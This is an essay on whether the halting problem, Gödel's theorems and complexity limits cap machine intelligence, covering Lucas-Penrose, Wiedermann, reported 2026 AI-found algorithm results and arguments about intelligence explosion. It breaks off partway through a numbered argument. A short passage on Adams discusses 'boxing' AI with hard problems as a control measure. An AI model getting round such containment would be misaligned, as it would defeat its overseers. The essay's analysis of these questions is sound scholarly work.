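The post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* derives a version of this theorem from the halting problem. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Suppose a system is both, and its language can describe programs. To find out whether a program stops, a computer can go through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that the program stops or that it runs forever. It will find one because the system is complete, and the conclusion will be true because the system is sound. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

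Arithmetic also has problems that no program can solve, even though its statements are about numbers, not programs. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* explains that for any Turing machine and input, there is an arithmetical formula that is true exactly when the machine accepts that input. The formula uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical symbols.

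A sentence that has no proof in one system may have a proof in another. If we add "F is consistent" to F as a new axiom, the larger system proves G. The new axiom is needed because, by Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and adding another axiom to prove that one produces a system with yet another.

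### From the theorems to a ceiling

People who think that these theorems limit machine intelligence seldom write out the whole argument. It could go like this:

1. An AI is a program on a physical machine, so it can do only what some Turing machine can do.
2. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, or list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods.
3. So there are problems that no AI will ever solve, however much it improves.
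4. If there are problems that no AI will ever solve, machine intelligence has a ceiling.
5. Therefore machine intelligence has a ceiling.

The first premise relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is widely accepted but unproved. Mathematicians have proved the second. The third follows from the first two, which leaves the fourth to examine.

Walsh gave a version of the first three steps when he wrote that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". Yampolskiy had made the same point in 2015, writing that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. He later replied to Walsh that superintelligence doesn't require solving such problems, which amounts to rejecting the fourth premise.

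I think Yampolskiy is right, and halting checkers show why the fourth premise fails. For any checker that never gives a wrong answer, but may output "don't know" or never finish, we can build Contrary as before, except that it also loops forever if the output is "don't know". When Contrary gets its own text, either definite answer would be wrong, so the checker can't give one, and Contrary runs forever. Now that we know this, we can add it to the checker as a special case and get a better checker.

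We can repeat the process with the better checker, and so on without end. Because the task is undecidable, any checker that is always right when it answers can be improved. The extra cases take up memory, though, so a computer of fixed size would eventually run out. That ceiling comes from limited resources and would exist even without undecidability.

Yampolskiy also suggests that machines might avoid many complexity limits by using quantum computing or hypercomputation (computing things that no Turing machine can). Quantum computing wouldn't help with the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though slowly. Hypercomputation would help, if it were possible.

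### Whether human minds escape

The theorems would matter more for comparing machines with people if they limited only machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argues that they do. A machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so we can write down its rules as a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, the system has a sentence G that the machine can't prove. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

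One could reply by building a machine that also produces its own G. Lucas answers that this would be a new machine with a new G, even if it added such sentences by a general rule. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that the machine cannot produce.

Turing (1950) had already discussed this objection. He answered that people had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that we often give wrong answers ourselves, so we shouldn't be too pleased when a machine does. He also pointed out that a person who outwits one machine has beaten only that one, and another machine might be cleverer still. Lucas replied that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, so even one trivial difference is enough.

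There may not be even one difference between the person and F. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent. If F describes all of that person's mathematical reasoning, it may be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could confirm that it is consistent just by looking at it.

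Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply. Lucas answered that people are "fallible" rather than inconsistent. In a standard inconsistent system every statement has a proof, but sane people don't assert everything, and they give up one of two beliefs when they notice that the two conflict. He also considered a machine that avoids asserting contradictions by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought such a machine would be too arbitrary to resemble a mind, because it would apply a rule of reasoning on one occasion and not on another.

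This is a reasonable defence of the idea that people are mostly consistent, but Lucas also needs us to know that we are. He concedes that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction, and that simple arithmetic might conceivably contain one too. He says that informal arguments can still justify a mind's confidence in itself. But a machine that corrects its own mistakes could offer the same arguments and might be equally right.

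Penrose revived the argument in two forms. In the first, he claims that we could recognise our own system F as sound because we would accept each of its axioms and rules. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which wouldn't be laid out as a tidy list of axioms and rules.

The second form is harder to answer. Suppose I discover that I am the formal system F. I know I am sound, so I know that F is sound and remains sound when "I am F" is added to it. So I also know that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, although it is supposed to include everything I know. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that I am a formal system.

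Chalmers, who credits the central idea to Daryl McCullough, shows that a similar contradiction appears without that assumption. Suppose a mathematician named Ada is certain that her beliefs are consistent and can reason about what she believes. Let G be the sentence "Ada does not believe G". She reasons that if she believed G, she would know that she believed it, so she would also believe that G was false. That would make her inconsistent, and she is certain that she isn't, so she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself.

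Whether or not Ada's mind is a program, she gets into trouble because she is certain that she is consistent. Chalmers is willing to grant that people are fundamentally sound, but he concludes that they can't know it beyond all doubt. Without the premise that they can know it, neither Lucas nor Penrose can show that people see a truth that no machine can.

Rapaport (2022) reports in *Will AI Succeed?* that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong. He also quotes Turing's 1951 remark that a mathematician's mistakes are an unavoidable result of the power to hit upon an entirely new method. The same could be true of machines, because a program that sometimes guesses, and can guess wrong, isn't confined to what one consistent system can prove.

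The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas's argument were correct, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Even then, the ceiling on what people can build would not be low. Lucas accepted that machines might do better than minds in nearly all respects. He also allowed that a very complex artefact might develop a mind of its own, although he would no longer have called it a machine.

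### Machines that build better machines

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used computability to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers describes Bringsjord's main argument. Ordinary AI systems are at the Turing level, meaning that they can compute only what Turing machines can, and a system at that level can never create one above it. Bringsjord concludes that a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach intelligence far beyond ours.

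A machine that could solve problems no Turing machine can would be a hypercomputer. One imaginary design takes a second for its first step, half a second for its next, a quarter of a second for the one after that, and so on, so it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by running a program for two seconds and checking whether the program had stopped, but nobody has built anything like it.

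Bringsjord's second step is correct for programs that only write other programs. If an ordinary program could write the code of a perfect halting checker, an ordinary computer could run that program and then run the code it wrote. Together, the two would be an ordinary program that solves the halting problem, and no such program exists.

But superintelligence doesn't need this step. Chalmers points out that if human brains are at the Turing level, then that level includes an enormous range of intelligence, from mice to Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of that range. His conclusion would follow if intelligence simply meant computational level, but then a mouse and Einstein could count as equally intelligent.

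The step may also fail for machines that can act on the world. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an AI could observe them, experiment with them and direct the construction of a device that uses them. In a more familiar case, no ordinary program can generate truly random numbers by calculation alone, but a robot running such a program could build a Geiger counter and point it at something radioactive.

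Bringsjord's secondary argument is that people already exceed the Turing level and that AI can't. Chalmers sees little reason to believe either claim. If our brains are natural objects that go beyond Turing machines, they must use natural processes that engineers might use too. Anyone who thinks people will always stay ahead would have to argue that their extra power comes from outside nature or explain why only brains could use it.

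### Wiedermann's hierarchy

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann also argued, for different reasons, that minds can exceed the Turing level. A standard Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, whereas people and animals keep receiving new information, and species evolve. Wiedermann modelled this as an endless series of finite machines, each of which inherits some of the states of the one before, much as one generation passes knowledge to the next. The series need not be one that a program could generate.

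He and Jan van Leeuwen had shown that such a series is as powerful as an interactive Turing machine that gets "advice", an extra string of symbols from outside that can be uncomputable. The advice can depend on how many input symbols the machine has read, but not on which ones they were.

With the right advice, a machine could solve the halting problem. For programs of a given length, the advice could identify the one that runs longest before it stops. The machine would run that program alongside the one it was testing. If the tested program were still running when the other stopped, it would never stop.

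Wiedermann found that a machine can solve more problems when given longer advice. This creates an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, in which each level can solve problems that no lower level can. By this measure, intelligence has no theoretical upper limit.

Wiedermann placed human intelligence in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how their statements combine "there is" with "for every". The halting problem is at the first level, because a program stops if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. The question of whether a program runs forever on at least one input is at the second level, because the program does so if there is an input such that, for every number of steps, it is still running after that many. Even a perfect halting checker couldn't answer this question for every program.

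Wiedermann proposes that human-level intelligence reaches the second level at most. He illustrates the idea with a machine that can revise its output. Given a program, the machine first outputs "runs forever", then runs the program and changes its output to "stops" if the program stops. Its final output is always right, but an observer who sees "runs forever" can never be sure that it is final. Machines that can revise their output any finite number of times can handle problems at the second level in this weak sense.

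All this depends on strong idealisations. The first is unlimited time and growth. A finite system has only finitely many possible states, and Wiedermann accepts that this makes it weaker than a Turing machine. The extra power belongs to the endless series as a whole, so no brain or computer has it at any one time.

Wiedermann also has to assume that useful uncomputable information arrives from outside. His proof shows only that suitable advice exists, and he admits that nobody knows a realistic way to obtain it systematically. Unpredictable events wouldn't be enough, because even though an endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly follow no program, it can't be expected to reveal which programs stop. Wiedermann warns that a bacterium doesn't gain the power of a Turing machine just because someone models it as one. The same caution applies to modelling evolution as a source of advice.

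Wiedermann also assumes that human intelligence belongs at the second level. He calls this a thesis, not a theorem, and supports it partly with Penrose's argument, which has the problem with Ada's certainty. The hierarchy ranks systems only by which problems they could eventually solve, so it ignores speed.

Wiedermann concluded that superintelligence was out of reach, even though his hierarchy has no top. The only theoretically promising way he saw for machines to go further was to use the physics of black holes. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer could receive, within a finite time, the result of a computation that runs forever elsewhere. The computer would have to keep working forever, and any progress would depend on physics that nobody has yet worked out.

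His conclusion also depends on his definition of superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that people couldn't solve even in principle. He expected future machines to solve the problems people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. A machine that did a century of human research in a day, in nearly every field, wouldn't be superintelligent by his definition, though it would be by the usual one.

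## Problems that take too long, and which of those limits are proved

Wiedermann's hierarchy does not account for speed, which is the sole concern of complexity limits. Unlike the halting problem, a problem with a complexity limit has a program that is certain to solve it, but the running time may grow very fast as the problem gets bigger.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines that your boss at Meta asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program that checks every group of 300 will find such a group if there is one. But with three billion users, there are more than $10^{2228}$ groups, and Fortnow says nobody knows a significantly faster method.

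### How costs grow

Computer scientists write n for the size of a problem, such as the number of towns on a map, and describe an algorithm by how its number of steps depends on n. They usually ignore constant factors, so an algorithm takes $O(n^3)$ time if, once n is large enough, it never needs more than a fixed multiple of $n^3$ steps.

The table compares three rates of growth. A budget of $2^{40}$ steps is about a trillion steps, and a budget of $2^{60}$ is about a million times as large.

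| Cost in steps | Largest n with $2^{40}$ steps | Largest n with $2^{60}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| $2^n$ | 40 | 60 |
| $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| $n^3$ | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

If an algorithm takes $2^n$ steps, each extra variable doubles the work, so a million times more computing adds only about 20 variables. If it takes $n^3$ steps, the same increase makes the largest solvable problem 100 times bigger, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The middle row, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, is only an illustration. It still grows faster than any fixed power of n, but replacing a $2^n$ algorithm with a $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ one would let the same computer go from 40 variables to 1,600.

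But constant factors can matter a lot. If an algorithm takes $10^{30} \times n$ steps, its running time grows slowly with n, yet it is slower than a $2^n$ algorithm until n reaches 107. At that size, both take far too long to be practical. The size at which a new algorithm starts to beat the old ones is its crossover point.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route between two towns are both in P. Membership in P is only a rough guide to whether a problem can be solved quickly, since $n^{100}$ is also a polynomial.

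NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding 300 people who are all friends with one another looks very hard, but checking a list of 300 names means checking only 44,850 pairs. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem doesn't need evidence. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains problems that are not in P.

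The most studied problem in NP is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which offers at most three ways to satisfy it. Here is a small instance:

- x or y or z
- not x, or not y
- y, or not z
- not x, or z

If x is true, the second clause makes y false and the fourth makes z true, but then the third clause fails. So x must be false. Setting y to true then satisfies every clause, whatever z is.

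With n variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Researchers had found faster methods than trying them all long before 2026, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) gives the record in August of that year as about $1.307^n$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, $2^{40}$ steps would cover about 103 variables at that rate, and a million times more computing would add about 52. Trying every combination would cover 40 variables with the same $2^{40}$ steps, and the extra computing would add about 20. Even at the record rate, the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

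Many other problems can be rewritten as 3-SAT. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Each country gets three variables, one per colour, and a clause that requires at least one of them to be true. For every border and every colour, another clause prevents both countries from having that colour. A map of 50 countries becomes a 3-SAT puzzle with only 150 variables, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also colour maps quickly.

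In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP can be turned into a satisfiability puzzle. The idea is to write the program that checks the evidence as a circuit of simple logic gates, then use a few clauses per gate to force its output to match its inputs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the clauses for a gate whose output z is true when x or y is true: "not x, or z", "not y, or z" and "x or y or not z". One last clause requires the whole circuit to output "yes". Any solution to the puzzle then contains evidence that passes the check.

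A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Finding mutual friends, colouring maps and 3-SAT are all NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of other problems, according to Fortnow. It is a theorem that either all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms or none do, but nobody has proved which. Calling a problem intractable because it is NP-hard therefore assumes that P and NP differ.

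### Limits that no discovery can remove

Some problems provably take a long time to solve. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which says that programs can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The proof uses the program Contrary from the halting problem, but with a time limit.

1. Write a program called Timed Contrary. When you give it the text of a program P, with n characters, it runs P on P's own text for at most $2^n$ steps. If P outputs "yes" within that time, Timed Contrary outputs "no". Otherwise it outputs "yes". It always stops, so working out its answers is a solvable problem.
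2. Suppose that a program called Quick always gives the same answers as Timed Contrary but takes only $n^3$ steps.
3. Add blank comments to Quick's text until $2^n$ is greater than $n^3$. This doesn't change what Quick does.
4. Give the padded text to both programs. Timed Contrary has enough time to run Quick to the end, so it outputs the opposite of Quick's answer. Quick is therefore wrong about this text, and no such program exists.

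The same argument works for any polynomial in place of $n^3$, because $2^n$ eventually exceeds every polynomial. So some solvable problems can't be solved in polynomial time by any program, including any future AI.

Timed Contrary is an artificial example, but there are natural ones. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time program can determine who has a forced win in a version of chess played on boards of every size. Their theorem is about how the running time grows with the board, so it doesn't establish how hard the ordinary 8 × 8 game is.

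The time hierarchy theorem doesn't settle P versus NP either. To be in NP, a problem needs evidence that is quick to check, and nobody knows of any for these two problems. A winning chess strategy, for instance, may need replies to exponentially many positions. We know that P is smaller than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies between the two, and nobody has proved that it differs from P.

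AI systems added two more proved limits in November 2026, both for arithmetic circuits, which build up an answer from the input numbers by operations such as addition and multiplication. One limit is on multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method needs $n^3$ multiplications. Computational Complexity reports that Google DeepMind got the exponent below 2.37117 in August, that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and that OpenAI then proved that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications and divisions. For n = 1,000, this minimum is about 2.8 million operations, against a billion for the schoolbook method. The proved limit is well below the best result that anyone had in August.

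The other limit is on computing the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the results for every possible choice. Anthropic proved that this needs circuits of size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where the Ω means "at least some constant times". This bound outgrows every fixed power of n, though very slowly. If the constant were 1, it would be $n^3$ for n = $2^{27}$ and $n^{10}$ for n = $2^{1000}$. OpenAI proved the same separation, called VP ≠ VNP, which is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

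A program that works on individual bits isn't an arithmetic circuit, so these theorems don't cover it. This can be a serious gap. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes two problems for which researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could not beat the textbook methods. Algorithms of a different kind have now beaten those methods on both problems.

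### Two exponents that fell slightly

The first of these problems, 3SUM, is to find out whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, sweeps inwards from both ends, looking for two others that complete the sum. This takes $n$ sweeps of up to $n$ steps each, or about $n^2$ steps in total. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for a network of $n$ points.

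Decades of work had sped up algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, but not enough to lower the exponents in their running times, which were 2 for 3SUM and 3 for shortest paths. Many researchers therefore adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower these exponents. They then showed that many other problems must be hard if these hypotheses were true.

Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that solve 3SUM in $O(n^{1.9992})$ time and all-pairs shortest paths in $O(n^{2.9995})$ time, for whole numbers of reasonable size. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

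The algorithm relies on earlier work by other researchers that translates both problems into checking, for each link in a sparse network, whether it is one side of a triangle. This amounts to finding a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry. The new algorithm modifies a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

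Researchers had mostly used those translations as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a translation from A to B also gives a fast algorithm for A if B turns out to be easy. That is why one discovery led to faster algorithms for a family of problems, including comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures.

The speed-up is tiny, though. For a list of a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2% smaller than $n^2$, and the constant factors could easily cancel that out. Even ignoring those factors, the new 3SUM algorithm would be twice as fast only when $n$ reached $2^{1250}$. Somebody may lower the exponents further, since nobody has proved that 1.9992 and 2.9995 are the best possible.

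### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, AI models refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. The old record of $1.307^n$ equals $2^{0.386n}$. If the hypothesis were true, researchers might have reduced 0.386 to 0.1 or 0.001, but they could not have gone below some positive number.

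According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an internal OpenAI model found a disproof on 16 October. OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day and announced it on 26 October. Anthropic announced a different disproof by one of its own models on the same day. Brunner and colleagues give the running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

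Dividing the exponent by n shows why. The result is a constant times $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which takes the place of 0.386. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, when n is $2^{256}$, and 16/256, or about 0.06, when n is $2^{65536}$. It eventually falls below every positive number, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but it does so extremely slowly.

The new methods would therefore overtake the best older ones only on enormous problems. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated these crossover points. In the favourable case of puzzles with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm would be faster only above about $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the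 estimate is $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables, a number with more than two billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm has even larger crossover points.

Majdoddin also proved that better constants can't fix this. He modeled a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and showed that, in this model, none of them beats the older methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. A practical version would need a new idea from outside the class.

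Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, but that improvements and generalisations usually follow a first breakthrough. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, said in the same interview that he felt vindicated.

### What the refutations leave standing

Hundreds of papers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, and *WIRED* ran a headline calling decades of research now "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues disagree, and propose replacing the hypothesis with an older and weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out solving satisfiability puzzles with clauses of any size in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time for any ε greater than 0, where L is the length of the puzzle.

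This hypothesis rules out a $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ algorithm for 3-SAT like the one in the table above, because $\sqrt{n}$ is $n^{1-1/2}$. The October algorithms are much slower than that. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes that they do not lower the power of $n$ in the exponent by a fixed amount.

Most of the old conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form. One example concerns the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through $n$ points on a flat map. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of $n^{0.49}$ or $n^{0.499}$, but not one such as $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the newer conclusion also rests on an unproved assumption.

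The new method also does not automatically speed up every NP-complete problem to the same degree. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it gives the same speedup for several well-known ones, such as finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. Other problems require the chosen points to form a single connected piece. A natural way to express this requirement in clauses takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving. A better way to write the clauses may exist, but the paper's search did not find one.

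Brunner and colleagues also consider what might happen if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails. The exponent might be $L^{0.5}$ or $L^{0.1}$, or the running time might be quasipolynomial, such as $2^{(\log L)^2}$, which grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than $2^{L^{0.1}}$. P and NP could still differ in all of these cases, so we would learn fairly little about whether P equals NP from refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

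People who cited these hypotheses as limits on what machines could do were partly describing a gap in human knowledge. People had searched for a faster 3SUM algorithm for decades without finding one, which looked like good evidence that none existed. Such evidence is weaker now that AI systems have found algorithms that people missed. But the refutations don't let anyone solve large, hard instances of 3-SAT. The exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths have barely changed, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are not polynomial and are useless for any instance that could fit in our universe.

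A hardness assumption can also turn out to be true. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which also has a version in Lean. The conjecture says that, for systems of simple equations, finding an assignment of values that satisfies even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. So if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can find even a very poor approximate answer in every case.

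Other unproved assumptions are still in daily use. RSA encryption, for example, relies on the assumption that splitting huge numbers into their prime factors is hard. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies have unpublished results that would break some current encryption. He doesn't know what the results are, and says that what he is sure of falls far short of a fast method for factoring.

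### How near an answer to P versus NP might be

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

Aaronson became much more optimistic in November, after AI companies published a proof of VP ≠ VNP and several other major proofs within days. He wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. The Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* also reports his change of mind.

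Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he doesn't expect to live to see a proof that P and NP differ, "by man or machine". Such a proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails on a problem such as finding a group of mutual friends, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights and algorithms that don't appear to search for anything. In a June post on the same blog, Computational Complexity (2026), he mentions a supposed method that looks only at the eigenvalues of the friendship network, which are numbers calculated from the table of who is friends with whom. A proof would have to rule out even a method that sounds this absurd.

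Fortnow also doubts that VP ≠ VNP brings a proof much closer, because arithmetic circuits may be far weaker than ordinary programs. For example, you can check whether an arithmetic circuit always outputs zero by giving it random numbers from a large range. If it doesn't always output zero, it will very rarely do so on these inputs. But checking whether a logic circuit always outputs "false" is as hard as 3-SAT. A proof technique that works on arithmetic circuits may therefore fail on general programs.

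Fortnow's record on AI is mixed. In June he saw a "huge chasm" between the problems that AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions that includes P versus NP. By November a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the same list. But his argument about P versus NP is more specific, and it still applies because none of the recent results provides a way to reason about every efficient algorithm at once. Aaronson's forecast relies more on the pace of recent progress, which is evidence but doesn't show how much work remains.

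Even a proof settling whether P equals NP might change little in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If P and NP differ, existing programs could still handle the problems people care about well. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL offer some support for this second possibility, reporting that programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently in practice, although some practical instances still take exponential time.

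## The argument that hard problems keep machines near human level

Several writers have used complexity theory to argue that a machine much smarter than us would gain little from its intelligence. In their view, the difficulty of most important problems grows much faster than the solver's ability, so an AI with twice our ability could solve problems only slightly larger than those we can already solve.

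### Naam, Walsh and Adams

*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by the science fiction writer Ramez Naam, argues against a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so fast that each new AI eventually takes only a fraction of a second to design. Naam thinks this is almost certainly wrong because most real problems don't scale linearly, meaning that a problem twice as big takes more than twice the work. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but exact models of molecules with more than a few electrons are still impractical. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the molecule doubles in size. Naam suspects that designing minds is similar, though he fully believes that people can build digital minds.

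Walsh, who also doubts runaway growth, says that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with a problem whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake", the idea that the more we learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge we need to make further progress.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, makes the broadest claim. He says complexity theory classifies problems by considering every possible method of solving them, so its limits apply to any solver, however clever. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. People face such problems everywhere, and he expects that an AI would too. He suggests we could build "boxes" for AI out of hard problems, much as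 cryptographers use them to protect messages, though he admits he has no exact way to turn cryptography into AI safety.

Adams calls the theorems about hardness settled, but his three examples are hard only if P and NP differ, and he acknowledges that nobody has proved they do. He wrote in April 2026, and that October AI systems refuted several other hardness assumptions.

### Naam's arithmetic

Only Naam, of the three, gives numbers for the argument. In his original post, he supposed that designing intelligence is an $N^2$ problem and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. He wrote that this AI could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

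He didn't show his calculation, but a simple rule gives the same figure. Suppose that designing a mind of level $L$ takes $L^2$ units of work, and that a designer of ability $A$ can do $A$ units. The best mind it can design then has level $\sqrt{A}$. If the team has ability 1 and the AI has ability 2, the AI can design a mind of level $\sqrt{2}$, which is about 1.41, or 71% of its own level.

By the same rule, the team, which has an ability of 1, can only design a mind of level $\sqrt{1} = 1$, so it could never have built the AI in the example. Gwern Branwen points out another problem in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on this argument: an AI doesn't have to design a stupider successor, because it can copy itself and get an equally intelligent one with almost no effort.

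Naam has since changed the figures. In the updated post, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19% more intelligent again, and so on until intelligence has doubled. This fits a rule in which a designer of ability A can do 4A units of work, so $L = 2\sqrt{A}$. The team can now build the first AI, because $2\sqrt{1} = 2$.

The new version still assumes that every designer has the same amount of time and starts from nothing, but engineers normally build on earlier work. If the first AI took 4 units of work to build and then does 8 more itself, the total of 12 is enough for a mind of level $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46. The table compares the two assumptions.

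| Designer | Level if each starts from nothing | Level if each builds on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Eventually | 4 | no limit |

Difficulty grows as the square in both columns, but only the first has a ceiling. In the second, the level rises by a little less than 2 each time, so every doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Progress could therefore be gradual, as Naam argues, and still continue past the doubling where he expects it to stop.

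The forum post *The AI explosion might never happen* discusses a later model with a similar division. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. If the returns to this research are above a threshold, each doubling comes faster than the one before. Below it, the doublings slow down, which the post calls a "software fizzle".

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about diminishing returns in much the same way. Walsh notes that if each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy replies with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Its terms also shrink, but their total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. To choose between these series, we would need to know how fast the returns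 diminish, and we can't learn that from complexity theory.

Naam has some evidence from Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. This never led to a sudden takeoff, and the time per doubling stayed roughly constant, which supports his view that self-improvement needn't be sudden. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, and the doublings continued for decades, partly because Intel spent more, rather than stopping after one.

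### The argument in eight steps

Gwern sets out the general argument, filling in the steps that its supporters leave unstated:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can do these tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. So the best agent can handle only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. An agent gets only slightly more reward for handling a slightly larger task.
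5. Slightly more reward has only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
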